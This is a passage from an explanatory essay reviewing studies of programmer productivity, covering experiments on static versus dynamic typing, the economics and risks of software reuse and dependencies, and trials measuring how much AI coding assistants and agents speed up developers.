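Python multiplies text by repeating it, so the function returns "15.50" written out 38 times. The program fails only later, when it tries to subtract tax from the result, and the error message points to the tax calculation. If the mistake is in the code for people who join mid-month, it can stay hidden until somebody does. Neither language detects the error if a programmer sets overtime pay at 1.25 times the normal rate instead of the contract's 1.5, because both are numbers.

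*An empirical study on the impact of static typing on software maintainability* (Hanenberg, Kleinschmager and colleagues, 2013) lists the usual arguments for and against static typing. Supporters say that it reports errors early and that type declarations document what a routine expects. Critics say that a type checker can reject code that would have worked, and that it makes simple changes harder because all the dependent code has to change too.

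### Scripting languages against C, C++ and Java

Prechelt compared 80 versions of the telephone-number program, written in four dynamically typed scripting languages (Perl, Python, Rexx and Tcl) and three statically typed languages (C, C++ and Java). The median time to write the program was 3.1 hours in the scripting languages and 10.0 hours in the others, a speedup of 3.2.

However, the volunteers who wrote the scripts had answered a call on internet discussion groups, and Prechelt thought that the weakest of them had probably given up without submitting anything. For 29 of the 40 scripts, the programmers rated themselves in the top quarter of their profession, though the volunteers also included a self-described social scientist and some people who were still learning the language. Many volunteers apparently didn't count the time they spent reading the requirements, which typically took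 the students about 15 minutes. They also had 1,000 test inputs with the correct answers, while the students had to pass an acceptance test on data they hadn't seen.

Prechelt checked the volunteers' lines per hour, which should have been suspiciously high if they had underreported their time or been much better programmers. In every language except Python, the median was between 22 and 31 lines an hour, and only four scripts were outside the range Prechelt had measured among the students. In the raw data, the median length is 81 lines for the scripts and about 244 for the other programs, a ratio of three, which is close to the ratio in hours.

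Prechelt nevertheless concluded only that writing a program in a scripting language takes about half as long, because the volunteers had several small advantages and he thought only large differences could be trusted. The factor of two is therefore a cautious estimate.

Typing may have had little to do with the difference. Most of the scripting programmers stored each dictionary word under its number in an associative array, a built-in feature that looks up items by key. Almost all the C, C++ and Java programmers wrote the search themselves, and some built elaborate trees of digits. The standard libraries of C++ and Java contained an equivalent of associative arrays, but none of the C++ or Java programmers used it.

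The static type checks also missed a common mistake. Half of the Java programs and four of the scripts crashed when given a telephone number with no digits in it. The Java programs usually crashed because they tried to read a character at a position that didn't exist. Java's type checker checks that a position is a number, but not that there is a character at that position.

### Early tests of type checking

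To measure the effect of typing itself, researchers need two languages that differ in little else. Prechelt and Tichy (1998), in *A Controlled Experiment to Assess the Benefits of Procedure Argument Type Checking*, could find only one earlier controlled experiment, which J. D. Gannon ran in 1977. Gannon had people write the same program twice, once in a typed language and once in an untyped one. On average they left 0.21 errors in the typed version and 0.64 in the untyped one. But the program worked with text, and only the typed language had a text type, so people using the untyped language had to manipulate the bits themselves. According to The Shape of Code's *Evidence for the benefits of strong typing where is it* (2014), the language had only about half as much effect as the order in which people used the two, and both effects were small compared with the differences between people.

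Prechelt and Tichy also describe an unpublished 1978 study at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. A programmer wrote two programs and saw the compiler's messages about type errors only after finishing them. By then he had found and removed all the errors himself. He thought the messages would have made little difference on the program that was entirely his own work, but would have halved the development time of the other, which used a complicated library. One person's guess is weak evidence, but later experiments found a similar pattern.

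In their own experiment, Prechelt and Tichy compared ANSI C, whose compiler checks that the right types of value are passed to a function in another part of the program, with the older K&R C, whose compiler does not. The 34 participants whose results they analysed were mostly doctoral students in computer science. Each wrote two small programs with windows and buttons, one in each version of C, using a graphics library that few of them knew. They were given an outline of each program and filled in 16 statements in one and 11 in the other, nearly all calls to the library.

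On the first program, the median time was 1.6 hours both with and without type checking. On the second, it was 0.9 hours with type checking and 1.3 hours without, a speedup of 1.44. Prechelt and Tichy's explanation is that people at first struggled to understand how the library worked, and type checking can't help with that. Once they understood it, more of their remaining mistakes were the kind that a type checker catches.

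The participants made mistakes in using the library about as often with type checking as without it, but with checking they removed them sooner. The total time that mistakes stayed in a program had a median of 0.3 hours with checking and 1.2 hours without. The finished programs had a median of one defect with checking and two without. The improvement was in defects that a type checker can detect, and the number of other serious defects hardly changed.

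### Where dynamic typing was faster

In 2010 Stefan Hanenberg of the University of Duisburg-Essen published a much longer experiment, in which 49 students worked for about 27 hours each. He created a new language, Purity, so that none of the students would have used it before, and made one version statically typed and the other dynamically typed. The students had to write a scanner, which splits a text into words and symbols, and a parser, which checks whether those words and symbols follow a grammar.

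Wadler (2011) summarises the results in *An experiment about static and dynamic type systems*. The scanner took 5.2 hours on average with dynamic typing and 7.7 with static typing, so dynamic typing was faster by a factor of 1.48. The parsers passed 60.2% of the tests with dynamic typing and 64.5% with static typing, a difference that could easily be chance. Random guessing would have passed 50%, and 25 of the 49 students did no better than that. With so many failures, the parser task could show little about the effect of typing.

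It Will Never Work in Theory's *An Experiment About Static and Dynamic Type Systems* (2012) notes that Hanenberg himself warned against drawing general conclusions from one experiment. Readers of Wadler's blog post objected that each student wrote the whole program and could remember all of it. They expected static types to help more when people use many libraries, change old code, or work on other people's code.

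Hanenberg and others tested these situations in a series of shorter experiments. Most compared Java with Groovy, a dynamically typed language similar enough to serve as Java without type declarations. In *Static Type Systems (Sometimes) have a Positive Impact on the Usability*, Mayer, Hanenberg and colleagues gave 27 students an unfamiliar library of 35 classes with no documentation. (A class is a template for one kind of object, such as an employee or a menu.) In each of five tasks, the students had to find the right classes and connect them correctly.

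Participants finished three tasks faster with static typing and two simpler ones faster with dynamic typing. The three tasks where static typing helped included one that involved six classes and one with a complicated nested structure. The researchers had expected no difference on the easiest task and an advantage for static typing on the other four.

Mayer and colleagues suggest that students using Java saw the name of a class in a declaration and went to read its definition, while those using Groovy guessed, ran the program and used the error message to correct their guess. Guessing is faster when there are few possibilities, but slow when an object needs several others, each of which needs more objects. The explanation fits much of the data on which files the students opened, but the researchers came up with it after seeing the results.

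### Tasks where static typing saves time

Hanenberg and colleagues then separated three kinds of work. They had 33 people, mostly students, do nine tasks in both Java and Groovy, on programs of about 1,300 lines. Five tasks required using unfamiliar classes. Two required correcting a type error, such as two arguments in the wrong order. The other two required correcting a semantic error, where the types were right but the program did the wrong thing. In one of these, a player in a video game moved to a new square without leaving the old one because the code lacked a call to the routine that moves the player.

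| Task | Median minutes, Java | Median minutes, Groovy | Speedup with static typing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use 2 unfamiliar classes | 8.0 | 9.6 | 1.20 |
| Use 4 | 9.5 | 9.4 | 0.99 |
| Use 6 | 11.9 | 16.8 | 1.42 |
| Use 8 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 1.23 |
| Use 12 | 11.2 | 17.4 | 1.56 |
| Fix a type error | 3.3 | 13.6 | 4.13 |
| Fix a type error far from where it shows | 1.9 | 12.5 | 6.47 |
| Fix a semantic error (wrong command) | 16.9 | 10.7 | 0.63 |
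| Fix a semantic error (missing call) | 4.9 | 4.7 | 0.96 |

The largest gains were for type errors, which isn't surprising, because the Java compiler points to the faulty line. In Groovy the program fails somewhere else, and the programmer has to work back to the cause. The gains for unfamiliar classes were smaller and irregular. For semantic errors, static typing gave no reliable advantage, and on one of them the median was much worse in Java. The researchers treated that result as inconclusive, because both halves of the participants were faster in the language they used second.

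These conditions favoured static typing. The participants had no documentation and only a simple text editor, and the researchers had renamed variables so that their names wouldn't reveal their types. In a real dynamically typed program, a variable that holds a customer is probably called "customer".

*How Do API Documentation and Static Typing Affect API Usability?* (Endrikat, Hanenberg and colleagues, 2014) tested documentation as well as static typing. It divided 25 students into four groups, with or without static types and with or without written explanations and sample code. All had to arrange the delivery of a kitchen using an unfamiliar library of about 2,000 lines. With documentation, students averaged 64 minutes with static types and 137 without them. Without documentation, they averaged 118 minutes with static types and 146 without them. Overall, static types saved an estimated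 15 to 89 minutes.

Endrikat and colleagues concluded that documentation makes static types more useful. The averages suggest this, with a speedup of 2.1 with documentation and 1.2 without, but each group had only six or seven people and the difference between the speedups wasn't statistically significant. The finding that documentation didn't remove the advantage of static types is more secure. Even that may depend on the task, since *Type Systems And Programmers* (2015), a thesis, reports an inconclusive result from another experiment in the same language, Dart.

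Petersen, Hanenberg and Robbes (2014), in *An Empirical Comparison of Static and Dynamic Type Systems on API Usage*, also gave their 23 students natural variable names and a full development environment, Eclipse. The students took a median of 18 minutes in Java and 36 in Groovy on the first task, and 11 minutes in Java and 23 in Groovy on the second. No student was faster in Groovy on the first task, and only two were faster in Groovy on the second.

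Part of this twofold speedup came from Eclipse's code completion, which was much weaker for Groovy. Better tools could infer many types without declarations, so a similar experiment today might find a smaller gap. Still, a programmer choosing a language in 2014 had to work with the tools then available for it.

Petersen and colleagues also describe an experiment by Samuel Spiza and Hanenberg that tested type names without type checking. Programmers worked faster when the code named the types, but one wrong name slowed them down. In Prechelt and Tichy's experiment, everyone had the same documentation with the types in it, and checking still helped on the second program. So declarations seem to help as documentation, and checking seems to help separately, partly because it keeps that documentation correct.

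### What kind of difficulty types remove

Most of the difficulty that static typing removed in these experiments was accidental. Someone had already decided that a delivery needs a customer, a product and a carrier, and the participants only had to find out how the library represented that decision. A type error is also a mistake in representation. Static typing didn't reliably help when the program's types were correct but its behavior was wrong.

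But the semantic errors are an imperfect test of essential difficulty. The participants who fixed the bug that put the player on two squares didn't have to decide how the game should work, because they could see what was wrong from the tests and error messages. To find the missing call, they mostly had to investigate someone else's code. The experiments therefore show that type checking doesn't help with every accidental difficulty, but they barely test whether it helps people work out the concepts.

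Putting more of the concepts into the types might help. In the payroll program, gross pay and net pay could both be plain numbers, and a compiler would let a programmer confuse them. If the programmer declares them as different types, the compiler reports the confusion. Somebody still has to see that the distinction matters, but the compiler then enforces it everywhere. Hanenberg and colleagues note that Java's type system is fairly simple, and that the results may not hold for languages with more expressive types, such as Haskell and Scala.

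The effect on a whole job is much smaller than the effect on these tasks. If a programmer spends a third of their time using unfamiliar code, and static typing makes that part twice as fast, the whole job goes 1.2 times as fast. Time spent writing declarations or working around the type checker would reduce the speedup further. This fits Brooks's expectation that another improvement in languages would bring a modest gain.

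### Small tasks, students and practice

The Java and Groovy experiments used very short tasks. In the experiment by Hanenberg and colleagues, solutions were at most about 15 lines long and contained no loops or conditions, to reduce differences between participants. This makes an effect of typing easier to detect, but it also leaves out much of ordinary programming, including most algorithm design, so the measured speedups probably exaggerate the benefit for a typical day's work. But the experiments also didn't require anyone to return to the code a year later or change it in fifty places, the situations in which supporters expect static types to help most.

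Most participants were students, and many had learned Java at university. Mayer and colleagues suspected that unfamiliarity with Groovy explained why Java did better on their easiest task, where types should hardly have mattered. An experienced Python or Ruby programmer might have habits, such as frequent testing, that make up for some of the missing type checks. Beginners may find static types a burden. In an introductory Java course that Hanenberg and colleagues cite, type mismatches took up about 18% of the time students spent on compiler errors.

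Practice is a more serious problem, because in several experiments people did each task twice, once in each language. Researchers do this to keep differences between programmers from hiding the effect of a language, but people are usually faster the second time. In the experiment by Hanenberg and colleagues, the people who started with Groovy were faster in Java on all nine tasks, and practice alone could explain that. The people who started with Java are a stricter test, because practice favoured Groovy for them. They were still faster in Java on both type-error tasks and the task with 12 classes. They were faster in Groovy on both semantic-error tasks and the task with four classes, and their times on the other three tasks did not differ significantly.

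Hanenberg and colleagues also counted those three tasks in favour of Java, reasoning that static typing must have cancelled out the benefit of practice. This is plausible, but with only about 16 people, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two effects were equal. Mayer and colleagues used the same method, and all five of their significant differences favoured the language that people used second. Practice can't be the whole explanation, because it should have helped both groups on every task, but it makes the three-to-two score hard to interpret.

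In the experiment by Petersen and colleagues, the first task of the session allows a comparison before students had any practice. The 12 students who used Java averaged 21 minutes, and the 11 who used Groovy averaged 49. The Java group was 2.4 times as fast, although this includes the effect of the better Java tools. Endrikat and colleagues avoided practice effects by giving each person only one task in one language, but their groups were very small.

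### Bug fixes in public code

Researchers can also study real projects, where the programs are large and many of the programmers are professionals. Ray, Posnett and colleagues (2014) examined 729 GitHub projects in 17 languages. They counted a change as a bug fix if the programmer's description of it contained words such as "bug" or "fix", and they adjusted for each project's size and age. Projects in some statically typed languages had slightly fewer bug fixes than expected, but the effect of language was modest.

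Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2019) reanalysed the data and found errors in it. For example, the original study had counted some lists of translated phrases as TypeScript code because their file names had the same ending. In the original study, 11 languages had a statistically significant association with bug fixes. After the corrections only four did, and the effects were very small.

Even with perfect data, such a comparison can't show that a language caused the difference, because teams choose languages to suit the project. A team writing an operating system will probably choose C and have different bugs from a team building a website in Ruby. The number of bug fixes is also a poor measure of how long the work took. If a Groovy programmer spends 13 minutes on a type error and corrects it before sharing the code, the project's history won't show the lost time.

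## Libraries and reused code

A better language makes it easier to write down the rule for taxing someone who joins mid-month. A library that already contains the rule saves the programmer from writing it and from most of the work of figuring it out. Brooks therefore counted buying software among the attacks on essential difficulty. The ceiling of 1/(1 − a) doesn't apply to reuse, because it limits only tools that remove just accidental work.

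The idea is older than Brooks's paper. In 1968 Doug McIlroy, who worked on the Multics compiler, suggested that companies and governments set up factories for standard software components. Brad Cox's 1990 paper "There Is a Silver Bullet" argued for interchangeable components. In *"No Silver Bullet" Refined*, Brooks agreed enthusiastically, though he thought Cox had misread his view of what makes software hard. Brooks wrote that programmers who build with larger pieces made by someone else avoid whole layers of complexity.

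Brooks argued that using n copies of a program multiplies its developers' productivity by n, since copying software costs almost nothing. Spreadsheets are an extreme case. By 1986 people, many of whom couldn't program, were using them for jobs that would once have needed a custom COBOL program.

### Reusing concepts and reusing code

In *Software Reuse*, Frakes and Terry describe a simple cost model by Gaffney and Durek. Let R be the share of a program that comes from reused parts, and b the cost of reusing a part relative to building it new. Compared with writing everything, the program then costs

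cost = (1 − R) + bR

and the speedup is 1 divided by this cost. If half the program is reused and b is 0.2, the cost is 0.6 and the speedup is 1.67.

Gaffney and Durek estimate that reusing only source code takes 85% of the effort of writing new code, because the team still has to do its own requirements, design and testing. If the team reuses the requirements and design as well, only testing is left, and they estimate the effort at 8%. A team building a program entirely from reused parts would therefore be 1.18 times as productive in the first case and 12.5 times as productive in the second. These estimates fit Brooks's view that most of the work in software is devising the concepts.

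In this model, a tenfold gain requires a b of 0.1 or less, even if the team writes no new code. IBM assumed 0.2, and an early NASA study found about the same. At that value, reuse can give a speedup of at most 5.

### What companies measured

The best-known company figures come from W. C. Lim's 1994 report on two Hewlett-Packard products, which Mohagheghi and Conradi (2007) summarise in *Quality, productivity and economic benefits of software reuse*. The first product was a manufacturing planning system of 80,000 lines, of which 68% was reused. Compared with new code alone, productivity was 57% higher and defects per line were 51% lower. The second was software for plotters and printers, with 64,000 lines and 31% reuse. Its productivity was 40% higher and its defects per line were 24% lower.

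Lim also found that using an existing component cost 19% as much as writing a new one. With b = 0.19, the cost model predicts speedups of 2.23 and 1.34, while the reported gains were 1.57 and 1.40. The model is rough, and Frakes and Terry note that nobody had tested such models against data.

Lim's productivity figures count reused lines as output. Mohagheghi and Conradi call this apparent productivity, and it equals the real speedup only if the team would otherwise have written the same number of lines. A general-purpose library usually contains code that a given program never needs, so the measure tends to overstate the speedup from reuse.

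In a later Italian study, a company assigned developers at random to two COBOL projects, one of which planned its reuse and took a quarter of its code from existing parts. In one set of data, that project's developers delivered a median of almost 38 lines an hour, compared with 28 on the other project. They didn't write new lines significantly faster. If a quarter of the code takes almost no time and the rest takes as long as before, output rises by a third, which is about what happened. The gain is real if the company needed the reused code. In the first period, however, the project with planned reuse was slower because its developers had to fill the library.

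Mohagheghi and Conradi also report a larger saving for a small mobile game. Building it on a design shared with similar games took 68% less effort, a speedup of 3.1, but they couldn't tell whether the same developers had built both versions.

Mohagheghi and Conradi expected overwhelming evidence of the benefits of reuse but found only 11 industrial studies from 1994 to 2005, none of them a controlled experiment. They also suspected that companies publish their successes more often than their failures. The most consistent finding was that reused code had a lower defect density, but in two large studies the reused modules were smaller than the new ones, which may explain part of the difference in defects per module. The productivity results were less consistent. *An industrial study of reuse, quality, and productivity*, which covers four sets of C and C++ modules, found that more reuse generally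 went with higher quality but had no clear relationship with productivity.

### Eight teams and one video shop

A study at the University of Maryland came closer to a controlled comparison, because every team built the same system. In *Measuring the Impact of Reuse on Quality and Productivity in Object-Oriented Systems*, Melo, Briand and Basili (1995) randomly assigned graduate students to eight teams, which had four months to write a C++ program for a video rental business. The teams could use libraries for windows and menus, text and files, and databases, and ready-made screens for adding and removing customers. Professionals tested all eight systems in the same way. The journal version appeared in 1996 as *How Reuse Influences Productivity in Object-Oriented Systems*.

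The hours in the last column are the lines delivered divided by the lines per hour.

| Team | Share reused | Lines delivered | Lines per hour | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 24,698 | 159 | 155 |
| 7 | 43% | 9,736 | 70 | 140 |
| 5 | 40% | 8,173 | 51 | 159 |
| 6 | 38% | 8,216 | 31 | 264 |
| 3 | 26% | 11,687 | 32 | 365 |
| 4 | 15% | 10,390 | 34 | 303 |
| 2 | 2% | 5,105 | 18 | 280 |
| 8 | 0% | 5,255 | 20 | 264 |

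Team 1 met the same requirements as team 8 in 155 hours instead of 264, a speedup of 1.7, although its productivity measured in lines per hour was eight times as high. The three teams that reused the most code averaged 151 hours, and the two that reused almost none averaged 272, a speedup of 1.8.

Even this may be too high, because the teams chose how much to reuse. Team 1 also produced about 7,900 lines that didn't count as reused, more than team 8's whole program, and still needed 109 fewer hours than team 8. Some of those lines were probably heavily changed library code, but team 1 may also have been faster. The teams with moderate reuse took at least as long as the teams with almost none. Melo and colleagues explain that team 6 built an unnecessarily elaborate interface and that team 3 had never programmed windows and menus before.

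The results on errors are much clearer. Testers found 157 errors in about 25,600 lines of new code and 2 in about 25,400 lines that the teams had reused unchanged. Fixing the errors took 336 hours in the new code and 3 hours in the unchanged code. Reused code that the teams had changed by more than a quarter had almost as many errors per line as new code, and the difference could have been due to chance.

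### How many uses repay a component

Reusable code takes longer to write than code for a single program. Suppose a tax calculator takes 100 hours to write for one payroll program. A version for general use takes 150 hours, because it needs more options, tests and documentation, and fitting it into each program takes another 20 hours. For n programs, the shared version takes 150 + 20n hours in total, while writing a separate calculator for each takes 100n hours. The shared version saves time once two programs use it, taking 190 hours instead of 200.

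In general, if building for reuse costs E times as much as building for one use, the break-even number of uses is

n = E / (1 − b)

The tax calculator example uses IBM's values for E and b. Ed Yourdon's rule of thumb was that a reusable component takes twice the effort of a single-use one. Brooks thought it took three times the effort, because he equated it with the full effort of turning a program into a product. Neither gave a value for b, so the table uses IBM's.

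| Source of E | E | b | Break-even point | Uses needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lim, Hewlett-Packard | 1.11 | 0.19 | 1.4 | 2 |
| IBM | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 2 |
| Yourdon | 2 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Brooks | 3 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 4 |
| IBM, reusing source code only | 1.5 | 0.85 | 10 | 10 |

Managers at Toshiba expected that a component would need at least three uses to break even. Favaro studied a project in the Ada language and found that simple components such as lists broke even after two uses, while the most complex one needed 13.

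A component may still take a long time to reach two uses. One of the Hewlett-Packard products recovered its investment in the second year, the other only in the sixth. Some components never find a second user. In the tax example, a component used only once wastes 70 hours and one used five times saves 250, so one success makes up for three failures. It is also difficult to guess what future users will need. A programmer named Ken Brooks told Frederick Brooks that he still had to adapt his own library the fifth time he used it.

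Yourdon described a software house in Manila where 50 of the 200 programmers did nothing but build modules for the others. The other 150 had to become at least a third more productive to make up for those 50. That is within the range of the gains Lim reported, but the margin is small.

### What firms would pay without open-source software

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may use, change and share. A component that thousands of firms use has a very large n. Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou of Harvard Business School tried to estimate the monetary value of open-source software, and Willison (2024) quotes their two main estimates, $4.15 billion and $8.8 trillion.

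The lower figure is the cost of rewriting all the widely used packages once. The higher figure is the cost if every firm had to rewrite every package it uses, as Nagle explains in a summary quoted in *Questioning the value of open source software*. Dividing the higher figure by the lower gives about 2,100, which is in effect the average n, weighted by cost.

According to The Decoder, the researchers combined a census of open-source code inside companies' products with data on the code that companies' websites use. The software company Tidelift points out that they valued the packages by the size of their code, so the estimate has the same weaknesses as counting lines. It also depends heavily on a few packages. heise online's *Harvard study* reports that code in the programming language Go accounts for more than $5 trillion of the total, and that 5% of the developers created 96% of the total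 value.

The researchers concluded that without open-source software firms would have to spend 3.5 times what they do now. World spending on software was about $3.4 trillion in 2020, and adding the $8.8 trillion cost of rebuilding the open-source code gives 3.6 times that amount. But firms would not rebuild everything, because at $100,000 per programmer-year, $8.8 trillion pays for 88 million years of work, far more than the world's programmers could do in a year. Firms would buy packages, share the cost with others or do without. The $8.8 trillion is therefore best read as an upper bound on what they save. The Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software, sponsored the research.

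### What a dependency costs

A library that a program needs to work is called a dependency. The first difficulty is finding one. Van Snyder of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory suggested to Brooks that programmers will write their own version if they think that finding and checking an existing one would take longer, even if they are wrong. Snyder thought that reuse had succeeded in mathematical software because the routines are hard to write and easy to describe. The same is true of the routines in deep learning frameworks, which supply the mathematics for training neural networks. In Prechelt's telephone-number experiment, by contrast, none of the C++ or Java programmers used the associative arrays in their standard libraries.

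The programmer then has to learn the library. By 1995 some libraries had more than 3,000 classes, and many objects had 10 to 20 settings each. Brooks compared learning a library to learning the vocabulary of a language, and recommended that library developers publish many examples, because people learn words in sentences.

Fitting a program to a library reintroduces the difficulty Brooks called conformity. If the tax calculator takes monthly pay and the payroll program stores weekly pay, someone has to write a conversion and decide what happens in a month with five paydays. Changing the library instead is often not worth the effort. Mohagheghi and Conradi review a study of 2,954 NASA modules in which those reused with major changes took more effort to correct than new ones. In another NASA study, components reused without changes had far fewer errors than new ones, but 22% of their errors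 were hard to correct, compared with 10% for new components.

Libraries also change after programs start using them. If an update renames a function or returns a result in a different form, every program that calls it may need work. The tax calculator saves 80 hours per program, and ten hours a year of such work would cancel that saving in eight years. But tax rates change every year, and without the library each firm would have to update its own calculator. Updates therefore make a library more worth using when outside events force the change, and less so when its developers merely prefer a new design.

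When many programs depend on the same code, a problem with it can also affect them all. In 2016 a developer withdrew left-pad, an 11-line JavaScript package that added spaces or other characters to the start of a text. Many projects that depended on it, often through another package, failed to build. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a flaw in Log4j, a Java library for recording events, that let attackers run their own code on a server by getting it to record a certain piece of text. Before they could fix the flaw, many firms had to find out which of their programs contained the library. A firm that had written its own library for recording events would have avoided that flaw, but its library would probably have had others that fewer people were looking for.

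AI coding tools change this choice by making new code faster to write. Suppose an agent cuts the time needed to write a one-off tax calculator from 100 hours to 20, while integrating the shared one still takes 20. Reuse then saves no time. If the agent also makes integration five times as fast, the break-even number stays the same, but each use saves 16 hours instead of 80, so an hour spent on updates or security checks takes up five times as large a share of the saving. This favours writing small pieces such as left-pad afresh. The case for sharing a database or an encryption library is stronger, because much of its value comes from earlier users having already found errors in it.

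## AI coding assistants and agents

Brooks doubted that AI would help programmers much, because he thought the hard part of building software was deciding on the design, not expressing it in code. His reasoning applies to tools that help a person express a design, but not to an AI system that does part of the designing.

### Expressing a design and making one

Suppose an employee on $3,000 a month joins on Wednesday 17 June, and the payroll program has to calculate the first month's pay. If the programmer asks for a function that divides the salary by calendar days, an AI system only has to express that rule in code. The employee gets 14/30 of the salary, or $1,400. If the programmer asks only for a function that handles people who join mid-month, the system has to choose a rule. It might count working days instead and pay 10/22 of the salary, or $1,364. Both versions run without errors.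 Choosing between them is essential work in Brooks's sense, because it concerns what the program should do.

The system may well choose correctly. It can apply the rule if it can read an employment contract that states it, but if only the payroll manager knows the rule, somebody has to ask them.

So "essential" doesn't mean "impossible to automate". Brooks didn't say that only people could deal with essential difficulty. His ceiling of 1/(1 − a) assumes that the essential work takes as long as before. If an AI system makes the essential work m times as fast and the accidental work k times as fast, the formula becomes

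speedup = 1 / ((1 − a)/m + a/k)

With half the work accidental and k at 5, the speedup is 1.67 when the system leaves the essential work alone, 2.86 when it doubles the speed of that work, and 5 when it makes it five times as fast. People also have to check the system's decisions. If checking takes a tenth of the original time, the speedup of 2.86 falls to 2.22.

Early AI coding assistants mostly completed a line or function that the programmer had begun. An AI coding agent takes a description of a task, searches the existing code, edits files, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. How much of the design the agent does depends largely on how much the description leaves open.

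### Early trials of coding assistants

In 2022, Sida Peng and colleagues at Microsoft and GitHub asked 95 freelance programmers to write a small web server in JavaScript. Those with GitHub's Copilot assistant took 71 minutes on average, and those without it took 161, a 2.3-fold speedup. Microsoft owns GitHub, which sells Copilot. The task also suited the tool, because programmers had written many such servers before and the researchers had already decided what this one should do.

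Zheyuan Cui and colleagues later combined the results of trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, covering 4,867 developers. Developers given Copilot completed about 26% more pull requests, which are batches of changes submitted for colleagues to review. The margin of error was wide, and pull requests vary in size, so their number is only a rough measure of output.

### METR's trials

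METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, got the opposite result in an early-2025 trial that randomly allowed AI on some tasks and not on others. The 16 participants, all experienced open-source developers, picked the 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and most tasks took an hour or two. One participant, Domenic, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript.

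The tasks took 19% longer with AI. Fortune reported that the developers had expected AI to speed them up, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster. If a task took 100 minutes without AI, they believed it took about 80 minutes with AI, but it actually took 119. Developers can't see how long the same task would have taken without AI, and waiting for its output may feel less like work than typing does.

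METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, converted from changes in working time into speedups.

| Trial | Change in time with AI | Speedup | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
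| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | −18% | 1.22 | 0.92 to 1.61 |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.18 |

Both later ranges include 1, so the gains could be chance. METR also thinks the estimates are probably too low, because some developers refused to join rather than work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

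Withholding a few such tasks can hide a large speedup. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 2 hours with or without AI, and one that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Together, the eleven tasks take 40 hours without AI and 22 with it, a speedup of 1.82 times. If the developer withholds the last task, the trial will show no speedup.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. One developer finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent ran, and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR concluded that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than they had been a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much faster.

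*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This supports METR's suspicion that the average speedup would have been higher if developers had submitted the missing tasks, but the reanalysis could not measure those tasks directly.

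METR's newest experiment avoids that problem by giving everyone the same task. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

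Nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so the 1.8 is the gain from a newer model over Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 itself speeds up such work, the gain over working without AI is larger. But this was one task with a clear numerical goal, and participants didn't have to decide what to build. The eight hours also count only active time, so the elapsed time may have been longer.

### How much faster developers feel

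Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent felt that AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much it increased the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

Both answers can be right. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. Building it by hand would have taken much longer, so the speedup on that task is large, but the dashboard matters little to the project. Without AI, the researcher might not have built it at all. When a tool makes some work faster, people do more of that work, so the average speedup across everything they now do overstates what they have gained.

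The respondents may also have overestimated the value. Looking back, they put the gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, although METR's trial from around that time found a slowdown. That trial covered different people and mostly one kind of work, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them, and judged that both were exaggerating.

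Only about 2% of the people METR emailed answered its survey, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. That suggests they value the tools, but not that the tools triple their speed.

### More code, little more finished software

Company records cover far more people than any trial. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed about 300 million work events recorded at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. It compared firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all.

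After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%. The number of finished tasks and projects did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton found no sign that the tasks had become larger.

They traced the gap to code review. After agents came into use, reviews took longer and contained more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. An agent can write a change in minutes, but a reviewer still has to understand it before accepting it.

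The 30% understates how much agents help the people who use them, because Chen and Stratton counted everyone at a firm that had adopted them, including those who never tried them. The comparison is also valid only if early adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend as the rest. The data end in March 2026, so they don't cover the models released later that year.

Other research has found a much wider gap between growth in code and growth in software. DeepTech's *MIT追踪10万名开发者，揭示了AI编程的转化真相* (2026) reports that MIT researchers who tracked 100,000 developers found that code output had grown 17-fold but software output by only about 30%. If so, the amount of code written per piece of software has risen about 13-fold. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) likewise reports that developers with AI tools can write much more code but don't release proportionately more new software.

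### Why 45 times the code is not 45 times the productivity

Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. It also reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September.

To be 45 times as productive, an engineer would have to finish what used to be an eight-hour day's work in less than 11 minutes, including meetings, reviews and decisions about what to build. If those used to take two hours a day, they would have to shrink to less than 11 minutes even if writing the code took no time.

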